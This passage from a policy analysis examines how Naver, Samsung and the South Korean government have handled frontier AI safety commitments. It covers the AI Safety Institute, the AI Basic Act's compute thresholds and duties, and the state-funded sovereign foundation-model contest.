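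| Pre-hazard: inexpensive tests of biology and hacking skills | Not needed | Naver tests a version trained not to refuse, in English and Korean |
| Hazardous capability: detailed tests with specialists | Not needed | Needed only if the cheaper tests give cause for concern |
| Security for weights and a rule for stopping | Not needed | Naver writes these in advance and applies them if the model reaches a hazardous level |

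The company could set the threshold for the first filter at the score of the weakest model whose developer has reported that it gave real help with a weapon. For the second filter, it could use LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark that Anthropic used in its biological risk assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR. Hacking exercises like those in security competitions would cover cyberattacks. None of this requires a laboratory or a large safety department. However, a small model trained mainly on chemistry could score low on a general test and still be dangerous, so specialised models should go straight to the second filter.

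Magic, which develops coding models and joined the Commitments in February 2025, has already taken a similar approach. Its policy describes illustrative danger levels for cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and biological weapons, and commits the company to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Stelling and colleagues scored Magic only one percentage point higher than Naver overall, so the approach did not earn it a good grade. But readers of the policy can see what would trigger the stricter measures.

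Samsung would need to publish only the score of its most capable phone model, the threshold score at which it would begin further tests, and a separate entry for the Gauss models that run on servers. If every score fell below the threshold, Samsung would have shown that it doesn't build frontier AI, which readers now have to assume.

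## What the Korean government did after the summit

On 26 November 2024, eleven weeks before the Paris deadline, the science ministry had Samsung, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research report on their progress at a conference in Seoul attended by more than 200 people. The companies covered risk management, research and internal governance under the Business Pledge, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*, which doesn't mention the Commitments.

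The ministry's review would have been a good time to ask about the companies' frameworks, since Naver's was five months old and Samsung had yet to publish one. An official may have asked in private, but no report of that has emerged. It is also unclear whether the ministry held another review after the deadline.

At the same conference, Yoshua Bengio called for more government support for ways to measure the risks of AI models. A Korean standards body, the Telecommunications Technology Association, presented the seven kinds of risk from April's Generative AI Red Team Challenge. The ministry planned to use the results to write a safety framework for generative AI, although the challenge had not covered biological weapons or loss of control.

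### An institute to support companies

The AI Safety Institute that President Yoon had announced at the summit opened the next day in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. The government put it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, as Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* had reported. The new institute's subjects include misuse and loss of control, so its work relates more closely to the Commitments than the November conference did.

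The first director of Korea's AI safety institute, the information security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would support Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). He had already talked to European officials about ways to help Korean firms obtain regulatory exemptions in Europe. Naver joined the institute's founding consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. The newspaper names only six of the 24 members, and Samsung is not one of those six.

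Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's mandate as both evaluating the risks of AI and helping Korean companies compete and expand abroad. These aims often agree, since a foreign customer may want proof that a model is safe, but they conflict when a test finds a serious fault shortly before a launch. Neither Kim nor the institute's description says that the institute has the power to demand a model from a company or to stop the model's release.

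In an interview in January 2025, Kim said the institute would start working that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for finding and reducing hidden risks. It would also evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. By July the institute was working on an "AI Risk Map" with IST, an American security think tank.

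Two searches found no published test of HyperCLOVA X by the institute. Nobody made a similar search for Gauss. The institute planned to keep its results secret, so it may have tested either model without the public knowing.

### What a home government is supposed to do

The safety institute is the obvious body for the work the Commitments leave to a home government: evaluating models, advising on thresholds and receiving information that companies can't publish. On the day of the summit, South Korea had also joined ten other governments in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The statement suggests that these governments might share information about models' capabilities and risks.

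The Commitments apply only to companies, so the government doesn't have to ask them for anything, and it can't advise on thresholds that a company hasn't begun to write. There is no public sign that officials raised the lack of thresholds in either company's framework, or that either company sent officials confidential test results.

Kim's confidentiality policy is defensible. A company is more likely to let outsiders test an unreleased model if they won't publish its faults, and a detailed account of how to get weapons advice from a chatbot would be dangerous. The institute could still publish the name of each model it has tested, the kinds of risk it tested for and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a careful review took place.

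### Three kinds of duty in the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act and its detailed enforcement decree came into force on 22 January 2026. They gave the safety institute a legal basis and, for the first time, gave the ministry some power to compel companies to act. Three kinds of duty could apply to Naver and Samsung.

| Duty | When it applies | Position of Naver and Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Training used at least 10²⁶ operations, and the AI meets two further conditions | Probably exempt at present |
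| High-impact AI | The AI could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in an area such as health care, hiring or lending | In January 2026 the government saw no Korean service in this category |
| Transparency | A business offers a product or service that uses generative AI | Both are covered |

The safety duties in Article 32 come closest to the Commitments. A company has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The last duty makes it a legal requirement to share information with the home government, which the Commitments only suggest. However, Article 32, as BSA (2026) summarises it, doesn't require a company to set a threshold for intolerable risk or to stop development if it can't reduce the risk.

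BSA, a lobby group for software companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, explains that the AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant harm to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. All three conditions must hold, so the article doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met them.

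The ministry's detailed rules for Article 32 were still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, and it is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted them. The draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it and submit fuller reports later. BSA wanted the ministry to wait for a working group that had been reviewing the Act since March. The group was expected to consider whether training compute was still a suitable test.

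One of BSA's objections is sound, although BSA has an obvious interest in delay. Suppose Samsung took another company's model, trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and used 2 × 10²⁴ more to adapt it for customer service. The total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. The draft doesn't define "substantial modification", but if the ministry considered this to be one and the other conditions were met, Samsung would have to assess risks from the whole life of the model, even though it had done only about 2 per cent of the training and might know very little about the rest.

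### How far HyperCLOVA X is from the threshold

The first stage of training for Naver's 32-billion-parameter model used an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations under the standard compute formula, or roughly 1 per cent of the threshold. The draft rules also count later stages and fine-tuning, for which Naver hasn't published compute figures. Those would have to use more than 80 times as much compute as the first stage for the total to reach the threshold.

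In September 2026, the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to develop an AI model for cybersecurity, The Korea Times reported. The consortium is building two "700B-class" models, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). The term presumably means that each model has about 700 billion parameters.

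The last two estimates in the table assume that Naver trains the models from scratch on 6 trillion tokens, as in the first stage of the 32B model, and that each model uses all its parameters for every token. Naver has not published either detail.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, first stage only | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| The 500-billion-parameter successor | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18% |
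| One 700-billion-parameter cybersecurity model | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |

To reach 10²⁶, the largest of these would have to train on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 700 × 10⁹) ≈ 24 × 10¹² tokens

or 24 trillion, four times as many as in the assumption. That is possible, but if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token, it would need many more.

Samsung hasn't published the figures needed for the same estimate. One name in the test code suggests a GaussA model with 30 billion parameters. A model of that size would need to be trained on about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which seems out of the question.

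The cybersecurity models show why compute is a weak condition. The consortium plans to test them at important national facilities and then release them as open source. A model good at finding flaws in a power company's network would help both the company's engineers and an attacker who downloaded it. If a dispute arose about Article 32, the ministry might well decide that such a model posed a widespread risk, but the model would still be exempt if its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

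The release may still be a good idea, because defenders need capable tools and attackers already have some. But the case for it depends on how much the models would help an attacker. Naver could test this, and the ministry could make the test a condition of its funding.

### High-impact AI and labels

The high-impact category, which Naver also uses in ASF 2.0, depends on how an AI system is used, not on its size. The company responsible must make a plan to protect users, let people supervise and intervene, and keep records of its safety measures. It should also try to assess the effect on basic rights before putting the AI into a product, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

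The definition of high-impact AI covers AI used in medical devices and loan assessments, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). It could therefore cover a Samsung watch that diagnosed heart conditions or a Naver service that scored people for credit. The government reads the category more narrowly. Jie reported that in January 2026 it described high-impact AI as fully automated and suggested that self-driving vehicles might qualify in the future. The definition doesn't mention full automation. Under the government's reading, a lender could avoid these duties by having an employee approve each of the AI system's decisions, even if the employee never disagreed with it.

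Companies were still unsure about the Act in November. A lawyer at a Seoul event said it was unclear who had which duties, and that the Act lacked adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). This matters for Naver, which is moving towards agents that act for shoppers.

The labelling rules affect both companies most directly. A business that offers generative AI has to tell users in advance that it uses AI and label what the AI produces. According to Digital Today, a logo or on-screen notice can be enough while the material stays inside a service, but downloaded or shared files need a clearer mark. Realistic fake images, video and sound need a label that people can see or hear. Samsung appears to be covered even when Google supplies the model, because the rule applies to businesses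 whose products use generative AI. The labels help against deception but would not stop a chatbot from giving accurate advice on making a poison.

### Small fines, later

The highest fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the ministry can impose it only after a company has ignored an order to correct a breach. Naver took in that much about every 80 seconds in 2025. The order itself might also be a deterrent, since it could embarrass a company that sells itself abroad as a safe supplier.

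The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Digital Today reported that the government would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as a fatal accident or a violation of human rights. The first year ends on 22 January 2027, but officials have not ruled out extending the grace period. Until then, the ministry is mainly advising companies, including through a confidential support desk.

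Spending the first year on advice is reasonable when companies don't yet understand the law, but it would be more reasonable if the ministry had finished the safety rules in that time.

### The contest for a sovereign model

While the ministry wrote these rules, it was also paying companies to build more powerful models. In June 2025, the government announced a programme to develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on) that Korean organisations could train and run without a foreign laboratory. SemiAnalysis describes the programme as a tournament in which teams receive subsidies for computing, data and researchers, and at each stage the losers' resources go to the winners. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the government selected the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

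The original target was about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. A model that reached it might fall just short of the Commitments' definition of frontier AI, but it would be hard to argue that it was too weak to need testing.

Naver entered HyperCLOVA X 32B Think. On 15 January 2026, the ministry eliminated both Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. Venture Square reported that NC AI's scores were too low, while Naver Cloud passed the performance tests but failed on originality. The vision encoder in Naver's model, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can process, came from Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reported that Naver had acknowledged using the encoder.

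Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reported that the ministry had defined a home-grown model as one that a Korean team designed and trained itself, rather than adapted from a foreign one. That definition doesn't clearly include or exclude a Korean language model with a borrowed encoder, so Naver had some grounds for complaint. The ministry allowed ten days for objections and invited eliminated teams to apply for an additional place, according to Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). But Naver said it respected the decision and wasn't considering a second attempt.

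According to press accounts, the judges used scores from benchmarks, experts and users, as well as an originality requirement. None of the accounts lists safety as a separate criterion, though it may have formed part of one of the scores. The ministry did say it had considered "ethical perspectives", but it was explaining its judgement on originality, not on whether the model could cause harm.

The decision at least shows that the ministry can examine a model closely when it considers a question important. After critics pointed out that one component resembled a foreign one, the ministry traced it to its source and removed a leading contestant because of it. In the same review, it could have asked how the model responded to requests for help with cyberattacks.

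### Sponsor and overseer

The science ministry now funds AI models, judges them in competitions and enforces the safety law that may apply to them. One advantage of this arrangement is that companies that want public money have a strong reason to cooperate, so the ministry could use funding contracts to obtain test results that it has no power to demand under the Act. It could, for instance, have the safety institute test whether each finalist's model helps users with weapons, and withhold the next subsidy until the developer had fixed any serious fault.

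The ministry has reasons not to look for bad news. If it had spent heavily on a model and the safety institute then found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay would embarrass the officials who chose the developer. The institute also has a conflict of interest because it is part of ETRI, which joined NC AI's consortium and so competed with Naver from August 2025 until the January elimination. Naver might reasonably have hesitated to show the institute an unreleased model during those months. There is no evidence that either conflict has changed a safety finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because the results are confidential.

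The government has continued to expand its role as a sponsor. In July 2026, President Lee Jae Myung addressed an audience in San Francisco that included the chairmen of Samsung and Naver. He said South Korea would spread AI through industry and public services "faster than anywhere else", according to Ji (2026), in *Lee's San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*. He also called for more responsible development. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reported that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced on 1 December that a free public AI service would open on 15 December, with a chatbot to help people with taxes and official certificates.

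LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still in the sovereign model contest in October 2026, and the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027. It was also planning a separate programme to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won (about 3.5 billion dollars) from March 2027. Bae gave the growing threat to cybersecurity as one reason, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), which also quoted critics who worried about paying twice for the same data and computing.

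The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026) reports that the ministry intends to pick a lead developer by competitive tender, possibly as early as February, and to combine private money with state investment in shares. The state could then own part of a model the ministry also has to regulate. If Naver or Samsung won the tender and the project met its aim of leading performance, the winner could no longer say it doesn't build frontier AI. Before it began training, it would need thresholds and a rule for stopping, and the ministry could write both into the contract.
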